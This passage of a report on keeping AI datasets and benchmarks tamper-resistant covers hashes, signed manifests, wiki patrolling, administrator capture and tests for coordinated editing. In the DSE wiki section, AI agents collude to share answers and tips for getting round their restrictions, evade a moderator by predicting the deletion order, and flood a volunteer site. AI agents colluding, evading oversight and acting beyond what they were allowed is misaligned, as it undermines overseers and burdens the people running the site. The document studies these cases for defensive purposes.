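If the maintainer later decides that B was right, the correction should be a new entry. Deleting the old entry would remove the evidence that kestrel9 proposed the change and mlee approved it. *AI Data Security* (2025) similarly recommends storing an altered item as a new entry with its changes documented and, where practical, using a signed database that only allows additions. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote this guidance with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK.

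Finally, anyone who receives a copy compares it with the manifest and lists any missing, extra or changed items. The user should find the cause of any mismatch before training. It may be tampering, but an interrupted download or a different way of storing line endings can also cause one. The NSA guidance says to abort a training run if the database fails its certificate check, and then audit the database for changes.

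Benchmarks often have questions that the maintainer keeps secret so that developers can't train on them. The maintainer can publish a hash of each secret question and answer now and reveal the text later, which shows that nobody changed it in between. If the maintainer hashed only the answer to a multiple-choice question, anyone could hash A, B, C and D and see which one matched. Adding a long random string before hashing prevents this, as long as the maintainer keeps the string secret until the reveal.

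### Hash trees and public logs

A full manifest is inconvenient for someone who wants to check one document from a corpus of millions. A hash tree lets them do so with a few hashes. Take a dataset of four items, and write H for the hash function:

h1 = H(item 1), h2 = H(item 2), h3 = H(item 3), h4 = H(item 4)

h12 = H(h1 and h2 joined together)

h34 = H(h3 and h4 joined together)

root = H(h12 and h34 joined together)

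Changing any item changes the root, so the maintainer only needs to sign the root. To prove that item 3 belongs to the dataset, the maintainer supplies h4 and h12. The user hashes item 3 to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, and combines h12 with h34 to get a root. If this root matches the signed one, item 3 was in the dataset when the maintainer signed it.

The proof needed two hashes for four items, and it needs one more each time the dataset doubles in size. Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, about 20 hashes are enough for a million items. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes, compared with 32 megabytes for a list of all million hashes.

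Hash trees also make the random checks in the previous section easier to trust. An auditor who publishes a few hundred sampled documents can prove that each came from the frozen version without releasing the rest. Two people with different copies of a million items can find a single changed item in about 20 steps by comparing the roots and then following the branch that differs. However, a proof that one item belongs to the dataset doesn't show what else is in it. To rule out additions, the user must rebuild the root from a complete copy.

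Signatures still don't stop a dishonest maintainer, or a thief with the maintainer's key, from validly signing two versions and giving one to most users and the other to a chosen victim. Carlini and colleagues suggest borrowing a solution from web security, where public logs list the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. The maintainer would enter every root in a log that only accepts additions, and users would reject any version whose root wasn't there. The root of the victim's version would then have to appear in public, where others could ask why it existed. If the log is itself a hash tree, its operator can also prove that today's log contains everything in yesterday's.

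### What dataset hosts offer now

Some of these measures are available on dataset hosting sites, while others are only proposals. In the table, Croissant is a standard format for describing datasets, maintained by the industry consortium MLCommons, and Sigstore is an open-source project for signing software.

| Measure | State in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| Version history on Hugging Face and GitHub | In use |
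| Signed changes on the same sites | In use, but many contributors need not sign |
| File hashes in Croissant | In use, but optional |
| Detailed provenance in Croissant | Specified in January 2026, with little evidence yet of how many datasets include it |
| Sigstore-based signing of AI models | In use |
| The same signing for datasets | Proposed |
| Public logs of dataset versions | Proposed |

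Hugging Face, which hosts many AI datasets, and GitHub, which hosts many benchmarks, both use git, a version-control program that keeps a history of commits, or saved sets of changes. The host controls who may upload commits, but git doesn't check the author's name on each one, so a contributor can enter somebody else's. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that contributors can prevent confusion about authorship by signing their commits. The site marks a commit "verified" if the signature matches a key on the contributor's account and "unverified" if it can't confirm the signature. Unsigned commits get no mark. The company says it added the feature partly to give benchmarks a secure source.

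Those signatures are harder to check without relying on Hugging Face. In *Location of Public GPG Keys*, an undated thread on the company's forum, a user reported that checks on their own computer could give different results from the website because some public keys weren't available. Someone replied that the site had no feature for publishing them and no date for adding one.

Another problem for long-running benchmarks is that maintainers leave the project and replace their keys. GitHub's *Persistent commit signature verification now in public preview* (2024) announced that a verified commit could keep its status after the contributor changed or removed the key. This preserves the history, but the badge on an old commit then records a past check. Someone investigating a stolen key still has to find out when the thief got it.

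Croissant is more widely available than its stricter features. Google Research announced in *Croissant* that Kaggle, Hugging Face and OpenML would support the first version, and the Open Data Institute lists Common Crawl, a major source of web text for training, as an adopter of version 1.1. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) makes a SHA-256 hash for each file optional, though "strongly recommended" for datasets with versions. Several of the specification's examples have a 32-character code in the SHA-256 field, half the correct length, so maintainers should not copy them unchanged.

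MLCommons recommends leaving out the hash for files that are still changing, because an outdated hash would cause errors. This is sensible, but it leaves the newest data unprotected when people can most easily tamper with it. In one of the specification's examples, the maintainer gets around this by writing each day's data to a new file and adding a hash at the end of the day, when the file will no longer change.

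The January 2026 version also explains how to record provenance for a whole dataset, a file, a column or a single value, down to the person who labelled a particular picture. MLCommons (2026) promotes this as provenance that programs can read and act on. But the specification leaves each program to interpret these details, and a maintainer can publish a valid Croissant file without any of them. One example in the specification lists each labeller's gender and age. An account name would usually be enough to investigate tampering, and publishing personal details could put volunteers off.

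Signing has advanced further for models than for the data behind them. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a tool that signs a model's files and lets users check them against the signer's claimed identity. The tool's developers worked with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), whose *Case Study* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle have adopted the foundation's model-signing standard. In October 2025, the listing for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still labelled the tool "Alpha", meaning that it was at an early stage.

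When OpenSSF wrote about model signing, it described dataset signatures as a later step. A talk at the scientific programming conference SciPy (2025) proposed putting models and datasets in one signed manifest, so that users could look up which models had trained on a dataset that later proved to be poisoned. Sharif has submitted a draft specification for signed statements about training corpora to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Anyone may submit such a draft, so it isn't evidence that a standard is coming. Maintainers can already sign a manifest with ordinary signing tools, without waiting for a standard.

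The NSA guidance recommends most of these measures, including a hash for all raw data and a signature from the person who made each revision. It also advises maintainers to periodically download the content on their own lists and investigate any changes. The guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI, such as government agencies and defence contractors, which can require their staff to sign every change. A wiki that required this would lose many of its volunteers. The guidance acknowledges that general web crawls have no reviewed original to hash, and it advises organisations that can't vet such data not to use it.

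### Valid records of dishonest edits

Suppose a benchmark adopts everything described so far, and ten contributors then each submit a false correction that favours model A, as in the example at the start of this report. They sign their changes, and the maintainer approves them, updates the manifest, signs the root and enters it in a public log. Every user's copy matches and all the checks pass, even though the answer key now contains ten false corrections.

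Matching hashes show that nobody altered the files after the maintainer signed them, but not that the files were correct when signed. Even a perfect record will preserve tampering that happened before the first manifest. Provenance records prove which account made a change, but they don't include the contributor's reason for making it or any private agreement between the contributor and the approving maintainer.

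The link between an account and a person is also weak. A signature proves that the signer had access to a private key, but the signer could be a thief or a program rather than the key's owner. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) points out that standard safety procedures don't cover insiders, or people who use false credentials or trusted names to modify a dataset. Mandatory signatures would make it harder to impersonate a trusted contributor, but they wouldn't stop an insider who signs with a genuine key.

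Ten signatures may also come from one person, since one operator can create ten accounts with a key for each. A host could demand identity documents, but that would exclude honest contributors who need to stay anonymous. It also would not rule out coordination, because different people, such as the employees of a public relations firm, can follow the same plan.

The record is still worth having because maintainers need it to test whether accounts acted together. In the benchmark example, it would list the ten accounts, when each change was made and who approved it. A maintainer who starts recording only after becoming suspicious can't recover those details for earlier edits. Some records, such as login times and network addresses, are too sensitive to publish, so the maintainer should store them privately and delete them after a fixed period.

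## How independent contributors find and undo changes

A complete edit history makes it possible to undo a bad edit, but somebody has to notice the edit first. Wikipedia leaves most of this work to volunteers, who choose which pages to check. They handle crude edits to popular pages well but do worse on pages that few people read. The system can fail completely when the people with the most power to undo edits are the ones tampering.

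### Six layers of checks

The first check is automatic. Soon after a contributor saves an edit, a model scores the risk, from 0 to 1, that somebody will revert (undo) it. The score changes nothing by itself, but people and other programs can act on it.

Bots, which are programs that edit pages, can revert the riskiest edits without waiting for a person. Wikimedia offers one called Automoderator, and the administrators of each Wikipedia decide how high an edit's risk score must be before the bot reverts it. With the multilingual version of the scoring model, they can set the threshold anywhere from 0.85 to 1. The guidance on Wikimedia Phabricator is to start high, for example at 0.99, and lower the threshold gradually while checking how many honest edits the bot reverts.

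Patrollers are volunteers who read a feed of recent changes from the whole site. Nobody can read every change, so a plan in Wikimedia Phabricator's *CRS* would let patrollers filter the feed by risk score. A patroller usually knows little about the page's subject and may spend only seconds on each edit.

A watchlist alerts contributors to changes on pages they have chosen. People tend to watch pages on subjects they know, so they can catch a plausible falsehood that a patroller would miss.

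Administrators can also protect a page by limiting who may edit it. *Wikipedia in Wartime* (Kurek, Budak and Gilbert, 2024) reports that within 12 hours of the creation of the English article "Russian invasion of Ukraine" in February 2022, administrators had restricted editing to accounts with more than 500 edits and at least 30 days on Wikipedia. That October, contributors agreed to extend the rule to every article about the war, a step English Wikipedia had taken for only four other topics. Protection is most useful against throwaway accounts. *Inauthentic Editing*, a Stanford case study of two party leaders' pages before British Columbia's 2020 election, found that most partisan edits came from accounts or network addresses with no previous contributions.

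Finally, some pages require edits to be reviewed before publication. Under Wikipedia's "pending changes" system, an edit from a new or unregistered contributor stays hidden from most readers until a reviewer accepts it. Most benchmarks review every change this way. This is the only layer that acts before the public sees an edit, but it is slow, and honest contributors may give up if the queue gets too long.

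Three checks that each missed one harmful edit in five would together miss fewer than 1% if their misses were unrelated, but the real layers tend to miss the same edits. An edit that reads like ordinary work gets a low risk score, so the bots ignore it and patrollers who filter by score never see it. For a subtle edit, the first three layers may therefore amount to a single check, because one low score can get the edit past all of them.

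### What a scoring model learns

A scoring model compares the page before and after an edit. The draft documentation for one of Wikimedia's models, *Machine learning models/Proposed/Language-agnostic revert risk*, lists the revision's content and metadata as inputs. The content includes the words and links that the contributor added or removed. The metadata can include the account's age and whether the contributor was logged in.

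Developers train such a model on past edits, using later reverts to show which ones other contributors rejected. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (2023) draws on edits in 47 languages and tests its model against ORES, the system Wikipedia was using at the time. The new model covers many more languages, but its performance varies between them, so a threshold that suits one Wikipedia may cause too many false alarms on another.

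*Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) presents a similar model for Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts. It converts edits into text and passes them to a language model trained on about 100 languages, though Wikidata has more than 300. The developers left out changes to rankings, which mark one of several recorded values as the preferred one. A contributor could therefore demote a correct value without deleting it, and the model would not score the edit. The developers also warn that people may rely on the model too much, and that tamperers could use its public code to design edits that evade it.

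These models predict whether an edit will be reverted, regardless of the contributor's intentions. That suits a system that tries to fix errors without accusing anyone, but it means the models can only learn from what volunteers have noticed. A false sentence that has survived for three years is labeled as a good edit in the training data. The labels are even worse on a wiki where a dishonest group reverts honest corrections, because a model trained there would learn to flag the corrections.

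### Why most flags are wrong

If contributors make 100,000 edits and 100 of them are harmful, a tool that detects 80% of harmful edits and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones will flag 80 harmful edits and 999 honest ones. This means only about one in 13 flagged edits is harmful.

The tool still saves patrollers a lot of time. At two minutes per edit, checking the 1,079 flagged edits takes 36 hours, compared with more than 3,300 hours for all 100,000. But a bot that reverted everything the tool flagged would undo 12 honest edits for every harmful one. New contributors would probably suffer most, because their accounts look most like a vandal's, and some would not come back.

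Raising the threshold makes the tool miss more harmful edits but flag far fewer honest ones. The first row below is the case just described, and the other two show invented results for higher thresholds.

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Harmful edits flagged | Honest edits flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 80 | 999 | 7% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 60 | 100 | 38% |
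| 40% | 0.02% | 40 | 20 | 67% |

A sensible arrangement uses two thresholds. The bot reverts edits above the higher one, and patrollers read those between the two. With the figures in the table, the bot would revert 40 harmful edits and about 20 honest ones. Patrollers would then read about 1,020 edits to find another 40 harmful ones.

The tool still misses 20 harmful edits, and they are unlikely to be a random sample. If 80 of the 100 harmful edits are obscenities and 20 are careful falsehoods, a tool that catches every obscenity and no falsehoods has a detection rate of 80%. Planting several kinds of error would show which kinds the tool misses, as it would with human reviewers.

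### How long bad edits last

When volunteers fix a bad edit, they usually do so within a day, as the revert times in the previous section show. Those times cover only edits that somebody eventually reverted, so they don't measure how many bad edits volunteers missed.

Some false content goes undetected for far longer than the claims about John Seigenthaler did. An English Wikipedia article about the "Bicholim conflict", an invented seventeenth-century war in India, lasted more than five years, until the end of 2012. Reviewers had rated it a "good article". An editor discovered the hoax after trying to look up the books it cited and finding that they apparently didn't exist.

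How long a bad edit lasts depends heavily on how many knowledgeable readers see the page. If r such readers see it each day, and each has a chance q of noticing and fixing the edit, the edit lasts about 1/(rq) days on average. If q is 1%, that average is half a day with 200 knowledgeable readers a day and 700 days with one a week.

Most pages are closer to the second case. One administrator told Kurek and colleagues that perhaps a few dozen articles on the war in Ukraine are watched by many people, while hundreds of thousands in the same topic area are on nobody's watchlist. The administrator was giving an impression rather than a count, but other interviewees agreed that the main article was in good shape and the outlying ones were not. Contributors can argue over the spelling of a small town's name for months without anyone else noticing.

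Plausible wording and hard-to-check sources both lower q. A patroller can easily see that a sentence has a citation, but finding out whether the source supports it may mean buying a book or reading another language. One interviewee spent many hours checking every claim in a series of articles about minor battles and found that the sources often didn't support the claims. Another had learned to distrust a sentence with six references, because that many usually meant people had fought over the sentence.

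### One moderator and thousands of edits

In 2026, AI agents overwhelmed the only person cleaning up DSE wiki, a small German wiki. The site was 25 years old and almost abandoned, with 20 edits in the previous decade, according to collusion.wiki, where researchers published their analysis and the agents' messages. The researchers found about 18,000 posts, nearly all of them on DSE wiki, under more than 3,700 names.

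Fortune (2026) reported that about half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Nearly all the edits came from network addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website*, OpenAI later acknowledged the event as a misalignment incident, meaning that the agents had departed from human instructions or safety rules.

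The agents had to answer a series of timed questions by searching the web. Many got the same questions, so they posted answers for each other on the wiki, along with tips for getting round their restrictions. They were passing messages, not trying to alter training data, and most of what they wrote would have made little sense to a human reader. The case is still useful to dataset maintainers because it shows how quickly a large group of accounts can make more edits than a volunteer can keep up with.

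The agents began posting on 24 May. Business Today (2026) reports that the moderator noticed what looked like spam on 2 June and began deleting pages one at a time in the evenings. Edits jumped on 16 June, and the agents made about 13,000 in a week. Over five days that month, the moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400.

One volunteer cleared 100 pages a day while 400 new ones appeared, so the backlog grew by 300 pages a day. Five days added 1,500 pages, which would take the volunteer another 15 days to clear. Three more volunteers working at the same speed would only have stopped the backlog from growing. Deleting all the pages from a given hour at once would have been far quicker, provided that somebody checked for honest edits first. Blocking accounts one by one would have achieved little because there were thousands of them.

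The moderator was also deleting pages in alphabetical order. On 19 June an agent worked this out and created a backup page with a name beginning "ZZZ", so that it would be among the last deleted. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* quotes the message it left telling the others where to look. Tamperers can plan around a predictable clean-up, just as they can around a predictable snapshot schedule or random sample. Deleting the newest or most-visited pages first would have been harder to exploit, and it would have disrupted the messages sooner.

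The volunteer moderator did not stop the agents. Visitors from OpenAI's network addresses appeared on the wiki on 21 June, and the edits stopped the next day, apart from a few on 1 and 2 July. The researchers think OpenAI probably intervened. The moderator needed another five weeks to finish the clean-up, which took tens of hours in total.

The researchers could rebuild most of the deleted pages because DSE wiki keeps a record of every edit longer than 64 characters. Anyone can now test these logs for signs of coordination. Some other wikis that the agents used record less, and a few pages are permanently lost. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers soon found more sites where agents had gathered.

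### What Wikimedia found on its own sites

The Wikimedia Foundation then searched its own sites for similar activity and published the results in October 2026. It found no evidence that agents had coordinated through its systems or compromised its systems or data. Some agents had written notes about their tasks on a public note-taking tool that the foundation hosts, but this did not appear to lead to coordination. Others had tried and failed to use the same tool to fetch data from other websites.

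The unapproved edits described earlier did not reach pages that general readers see. Wikipedia allows bots to edit only if their operators disclose them and get the community's approval.

The larger effect was on the servers. Agents that the foundation attributes to OpenAI made millions of automated requests, downloaded millions of pages and ran hundreds of thousands of searches on Wikidata. This traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of Wikidata's search service in May.

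The findings are reassuring about what happened, but they are little evidence of how well Wikipedia would cope with a flood like the one on DSE wiki. The agents mostly stayed away from articles, so volunteers never had to defend those pages. The investigation also focused on OpenAI's agents, and the foundation described even that as difficult. The search could have missed agents from other companies, or ones that behaved more like ordinary contributors.

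### When administrators do the tampering

All of these checks assume that reviewers judge edits independently and want the page to be accurate. That assumption failed on Croatian Wikipedia, where from at least 2011 until 2020 a small group of administrators introduced far-right bias and disinformation, and reverted or blocked people who objected.

Between 2017 and 2020, for example, the article on Jasenovac called it a "collection and labor camp". Jasenovac was a concentration and extermination camp that Croatia's fascist Ustaše regime ran during the Second World War. The article also gave the death tolls claimed by Holocaust deniers the same weight as those of professional historians.

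The defences for snapshots in the previous section would have failed here. A developer who waited a week for corrections would have copied the same text, because the administrators were reverting the corrections. Choosing the last version that a trusted reviewer had approved would not have helped either, since the administrators were the trusted reviewers.

Serbian Wikipedia launched in the same month as Croatian Wikipedia, in a closely related language, and was just as tempting a target for nationalists, but it largely escaped capture. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) examines why, using interviews with 15 people, including contributors to both Wikipedias and others who worked across many languages. It concludes that three conditions together had left the Croatian site open to capture.

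Croatian Wikipedia was an attractive target because it had a large audience and readers who cared about national history. The Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian Wikipedias had far fewer active editors, about 40 a month each compared with 181 on the Croatian site and 318 on the Serbian one, yet neither suffered a similar takeover. The researchers think they were less attractive targets because Bosnian Wikipedia had a small audience and few people searched for articles in "Serbo-Croatian".

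Croatian Wikipedia was also slow to share power. A founder of Serbian Wikipedia recalled making anyone who stayed for a month an administrator, and letting anyone who stayed for two months appoint administrators. Croatian Wikipedia's founding editors gradually left between 2005 and 2007, and for a time one man in the next group was almost the only active editor who could appoint administrators. Another leader of that group organised his allies in private chats on Discord and Telegram, where they agreed on their positions before each public discussion.

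According to a volunteer who had handled several misconduct cases, this second leader also installed two friendly "checkusers". Checkusers are the main investigators of sockpuppets because they can see the network addresses behind accounts. One of the two later fabricated network address data. A maintainer who stores private login records to investigate tampering also risks fabricated evidence if only one group can read the records.

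The third condition was a lack of written rules on Croatian Wikipedia. Even in June 2021, after the takeover had ended, its page on administrators gave no procedure for removing them. One contributor compared the administrators to medieval lords and everyone else to serfs. Serbian Wikipedia did have a removal procedure, and only accounts at least three months old with enough recent edits could vote. This made it hard to rig a vote with sockpuppets, a common tactic of the Croatian group.

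Giving a newcomer administrator's powers after a month could make tampering easier. Kharazian and colleagues accept that openness has risks, but argue that it brought in enough people with different opinions to keep any one faction from taking over. A Serbian contributor described the community as split about evenly between liberals and right-wingers. The rules also limited what a bad administrator could do.

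The explanation is plausible, though a comparison of two wikis can't show how much each condition mattered. Serbian also has more speakers than Croatian, about 7.3 million compared with 4.9 million, so its Wikipedia would probably have had more reviewers anyway. The interviewees already knew the outcome of the events they were recalling. Contributors have reported similar problems on Azerbaijani Wikipedia, including sockpuppets, abusive blocks and decisions made in private chat groups, which suggests that the Croatian case was not isolated.

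Volunteers did much of the work to end the takeover, and by 2020 many of the administrators had lost their powers. Even then, the repair was slow. Many good contributors had left, and a newer administrator said that fighting vandalism took up time needed to write better rules.

### Shared beliefs without a shared plan

Reviewers can also fail together without any secret agreement, because people who rely on the same false reports can make the same false edits. The 13 editors whom Kurek and colleagues interviewed between October 2023 and January 2024 saw a great deal of disruptive editing from both the Russian and the Ukrainian side, but no clear evidence that either government had organised it. Several thought that many pro-Russian contributors were private individuals who got their news from Russian state media.

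Careful editors have a milder version of this problem. English Wikipedia had ruled out most Russian state media as sources before the invasion of Ukraine, and many interviewees thought this had kept out a lot of false claims. But one pointed out that Western news outlets were sometimes reluctant to report that Ukraine was losing, and that Wikipedia editors could not add this until those outlets reported it. A hundred honest reviewers who check a claim against the same five newspapers provide much less protection than a hundred independent checks would.

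Experienced contributors with an agenda caused more trouble than newcomers. They had passed the 500-edit threshold, so page protection didn't stop them, and they knew the rules well enough to apply them selectively. One interviewee spent days trying to get the article to give the Ukrainian president his title, as it did for the Russian president, while other editors kept insisting that a title needs to appear only once. When editors reported such behaviour, some of the accused filed complaints against them in return.

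Arguing over contested pages wears reviewers down. One said he was willing to spend time on the problem but not "to get kicked in the teeth for it". Contested pages can therefore lose reviewers when they are most needed, and a group that can't win an argument on the evidence may still win by outlasting everyone else.

Six interviewees thought Wikipedia had coped fairly well overall, three were lukewarm, three were mostly negative and one had no opinion. Kurek and colleagues recruited most of them from among the main article's busiest editors, who then recommended one another, so people who had given up on the topic are probably underrepresented.

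### Conditions for repair on other datasets

Most benchmarks and code repositories have far fewer volunteers than Wikipedia, but their maintainers can still check whether their own projects have the conditions that make repair effective on Wikipedia.

The most basic requirement is enough reviewers for the number of edits. A maintainer can compare the two each week and slow down new submissions before the backlog grows too large. The total number of reviewers can be misleading, because they may all be watching the same popular items. A more useful measure is the number of items nobody has looked at since their last change, and maintainers can send reviewers to those items.

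Reviewers also need separate interests, because ten reviewers from one company are little better than one if they all answer to the same manager. A benchmark's maintainers could require two people to approve each change to the answer key, neither of whom works for a company whose model would gain from the change. Rivals make useful reviewers for each other, as long as somebody neutral can settle their disputes.

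Everyone should be able to see a dataset's history, including the reasons for each decision. Croatian Wikipedia kept a public record of its edits throughout its takeover, but the group that took it over settled its positions in private chats. A maintainer can ask reviewers to give their reasons in public, with exceptions for personal data and open investigations. A visible history also makes it easy to restore an earlier version on the live site, though rolling back a dataset that people have already downloaded takes more work.

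Finally, somebody must be able to remove a maintainer who abuses the position. Many benchmarks have only one or two maintainers, who control the files, the submission form and the list of reviewers. The project can write down a removal procedure before a dispute arises, and set a minimum account age for voting so that sockpuppets can't decide the result. It also helps if an outside organisation, such as a university or the site that hosts the files, has a copy of the full history and the authority to hand the project to someone else.

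## Testing whether contributors acted together

Volunteers mostly judge edits one at a time, so they can undo every bad edit they notice without learning that the same group keeps making them. To find that out, the maintainer has to compare contributors with one another. Honest contributors also resemble each other somewhat, because they work on the same popular pages and react to the same events. The maintainer therefore needs a null model, which describes what the data would look like if contributors acted independently. Only resemblance beyond what the null model predicts can be evidence of coordination.

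Most of these methods come from research on social media, where platforms have published lists of accounts that they attribute to information operations. Researchers can check their results against those lists. Few shared AI training or benchmark datasets have similar lists of contributors.

### From an edit log to a short list

The maintainer begins by choosing traces, which are the kinds of evidence that coordinated accounts are likely to leave.

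| Trace | What to compare | Innocent reason for a match |
|---|---|---|
| Same items | The pages or questions that both accounts edited | A shared interest |
| Close times | Edits to the same item within an hour or a day | A news event |
| Shared wording | Phrases in the edits or in the comments on them | A template or an editing tool |
| Shared sources | The web pages that both accounts cite | A widely read article |

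The maintainer next measures how similar each pair of contributors is on each trace, giving less weight to items that many people edit. The maintainer then uses the null model to work out how often independent contributors would match that closely, links the pairs that match far more closely than expected, and collects linked accounts into groups. Finally, people review what each group did.

In *Israel-Hamas War on X*, Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026) followed most of these steps with 4.5 million tweets, but used a strict cut-off instead of a null model. They compared users by the accounts they retweeted and by their hashtags, web links, wording and images, then kept only the top 1 in 100,000 similarity scores. This left 11 groups of at least six accounts, about 540 accounts in total, and the researchers examined each group by hand. Every remaining pair of accounts matched on either retweets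 or wording, but not both. A cut-off like this always keeps some pairs, even if nobody coordinated, so the conclusions depend heavily on the manual examination.

### A small example

Imagine a wiki with 100 contributors who make four edits each. Two busy pages receive 50 edits apiece, and 150 quiet pages receive two apiece. Four of the accounts edited these pages:

| Account | Busy pages | Quiet pages |
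|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1 | 11, 12, 13 |
| Birch | 2 | 11, 12, 14 |
| Cedar | 1, 2 | 15, 16 |
| Dogwood | 1, 2 | 17, 18 |

Ash and Birch have two pages in common, and so do Cedar and Dogwood. But half of all contributors edited each busy page, while nobody except Ash and Birch edited pages 11 and 12. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, discount popular items with this formula:

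weight = ln(1 + number of contributors / number who edited the item)

A busy page gets a weight of ln(1 + 100/50), or 1.10, and a quiet page gets ln(1 + 100/2), or 3.93. The similarity of two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights, which runs from 0 for no pages in common to 1 for identical lists. Here both accounts in each of the two pairs have lists of the same length, so the calculation is short:

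Ash and Birch: (2 × 3.93²) / (1.10² + 3 × 3.93²) = 0.65

Cedar and Dogwood: (2 × 1.10²) / (2 × 1.10² + 2 × 3.93²) = 0.07

The other four pairs share one busy page each and score 0.03.

To judge whether the match between Ash and Birch is surprising, the maintainer can run a permutation test, which builds a null model by shuffling the data many times. The maintainer lists the 400 edits with one column for accounts and one for pages, then shuffles the page column. Every account still has four edits and every page keeps its original number of edits, but any link between particular accounts and pages is gone. Ash and Birch share two or more quiet pages in about one in 4,000 shuffles, while Cedar and Dogwood each edit both busy pages in about one in 50.

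A one-in-4,000 match would be strong evidence if a volunteer had reported Ash and Birch before anyone ran the test. But 100 contributors make 4,950 pairs, so a maintainer who searched them all would expect at least one match this good even on an honest wiki.

### Fifty million pairs

The problem gets worse as the number of contributors grows. With 10,000 contributors, there are about 50 million pairs (10,000 × 9,999 / 2). A test that wrongly links one honest pair in a million would still produce about 50 false links, involving up to 100 people. If the dataset also has a ring of ten sockpuppets and the test finds all 45 links between them, more than half of the reported links would still be false, and the honest people flagged could outnumber the sockpuppets ten to one.

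To have only a 5% chance of a single false link, the maintainer would need an error rate of one in a billion per pair. A permutation test can't easily measure such small probabilities. Its p-value, the estimated chance that independent contributors would match at least this well, is

p = (1 + shuffles that match at least as well) / (1 + all shuffles)

Silva and colleagues drew 100,000 random comparisons for each combination of activity levels, so their smallest possible p-value is about 1 in 100,000. In a dataset with 50 million honest pairs, about 500 would reach that value by chance.

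The maintainer can reduce the problem by testing fewer pairs, such as only pairs of accounts that volunteers have reported. The choice of pairs must not depend on the trace being tested. For example, picking the accounts that share the most pages and then testing whether they share many pages would guarantee a positive result.

Combining traces also helps. Silva and colleagues compared keeping the smallest p-value for each pair with multiplying the p-values, and multiplying did slightly better. However, the product is no longer a true probability, because the traces aren't independent. For example, two people who read the same news story may cite it on the same page within the same hour. The researchers also didn't correct for the number of pairs, so their scores can rank accounts by suspicion but don't give the chance that an account is innocent.

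A group of contributors who are all linked to each other is stronger evidence of coordination than a single linked pair. If 50 false links fell at random among 10,000 contributors, the chance of even one triangle, meaning three contributors all linked to each other, would be about one in six million. In practice, false links tend to cluster, which makes innocent groups more likely. Ten railway enthusiasts may all resemble each other because of their shared interest, and on a network diagram they would look the same as ten sockpuppets.

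### Allowing for busy contributors

Everyone in the small example made four edits, but real contributors vary widely in how much they edit. According to *Editorial Trajectories in Wikipedia Reflect Underlying Hyperlink Structure* (2026), about 0.08% of editors had made at least 1,000 edits, and they accounted for 61% of all edits. Two people that active will have edited many of the same pages without having heard of each other, so a null model that treated everyone as equally active would flag Wikipedia's most active editors first.

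Similarity between independent accounts can rise sharply with their activity. Silva and colleagues looked at hashtags in a Twitter dataset that contained accounts from a Cuban information operation. The typical similarity would be about 0.2 among independent accounts that had each used ten hashtags, but above 0.9 among those that had used 500. Two pairs in the data both scored about 0.74. The p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair and above 0.9 for the more active pair, so nearly all independent pairs as active as the second would have been more alike.

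The researchers tested the method on nine Twitter datasets with 152,000 accounts, about 10,000 of which Twitter had attributed to information operations. They measured how often the method ranked a known member of an operation as more suspicious than an ordinary account, where guessing would give 50%. The best version averaged about 75%, but results varied widely between operations. It separated the two groups almost perfectly in a Venezuelan operation and scored 97% in the Cuban one. In one Iranian operation it scored 34%, which means it usually ranked ordinary accounts as more suspicious than known members.

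Those scores also leave out the least active accounts. To be included, an account needed at least ten posts with a given kind of trace and at least ten different items that other people had also used. Only about half of the known members met these conditions, and in another Iranian operation only 9% did. An operator who opens a new account for every few edits would escape this kind of test.

A large campaign can also hide itself by making the items it targets popular. If 40 sockpuppets edit one obscure page, the page no longer counts as obscure, so the formula gives less weight to the match between those accounts. The maintainer can check for this by calculating the weights from a period before the suspected campaign began.

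### A permutation test that could not fail

Researchers can easily build a null model that makes coordination look certain. Murtuza (2026) describes doing so by accident in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, using the public logs of DSE wiki, a small German wiki where thousands of AI agents exchanged messages.

Murtuza tested whether different agents tended to edit the same page at around the same time. The test counts the pairs of edits that different agents made to the same page within 24 hours of each other. It then shuffles the agents' names among the edits 2,000 times and repeats the count after each shuffle. If agents often followed one another onto a page, the real log should contain more of these pairs than the shuffled logs.

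Before shuffling began, the first version of the program used the agents' real names to remove every pair in which both edits came from the same agent. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs were therefore cross-agent, and the p-value of about 0.0005 misleadingly looked like overwhelming evidence of coordination.

A page with three edits, by agents X, X and Y, shows why this makes the test invalid. Two of its three pairs are cross-agent. The faulty program dropped the X–X pair and kept the other two, so the page's real score was 100%. If a shuffle then changed the order of the names to Y, X, X, one of the two remaining pairs would become X–X, and the score would fall to 50%. Shuffling can lower the score but never raise it. The real log therefore scored higher than all 2,000 shuffles, giving a p-value of 1/2,001, the smallest possible with 2,000 shuffles. Almost any log would have given the same result,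 including one from a wiki where nobody cooperated. Murtuza noticed the mistake only because the number of cross-agent pairs exactly equaled the total number of pairs.

The corrected program lists the pairs without using the names. The main test covered 606 agents with at least five edits each and left out eight general pages, such as the front page. Of 27,162 pairs, 24,052 (89%) were cross-agent, fewer than in the shuffled logs. The difference was statistically significant (p ≈ 0.001) and in the opposite direction from the first result, because agents returned more often than chance would predict to pages they had just edited. The direction stayed the same when Murtuza changed the minimum number of edits to one, three or ten.

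### Why cooperation didn't show up

The agents' messages show that they cooperated. Murtuza found that 4,320 of 13,692 edits (32%) contained language typical of the agents' messages to each other, such as "relay", "cohort" and requests for a status update. The logs also link 62 edits by 53 agents to particular deletions by the moderator, after which the agents restored the deleted pages.

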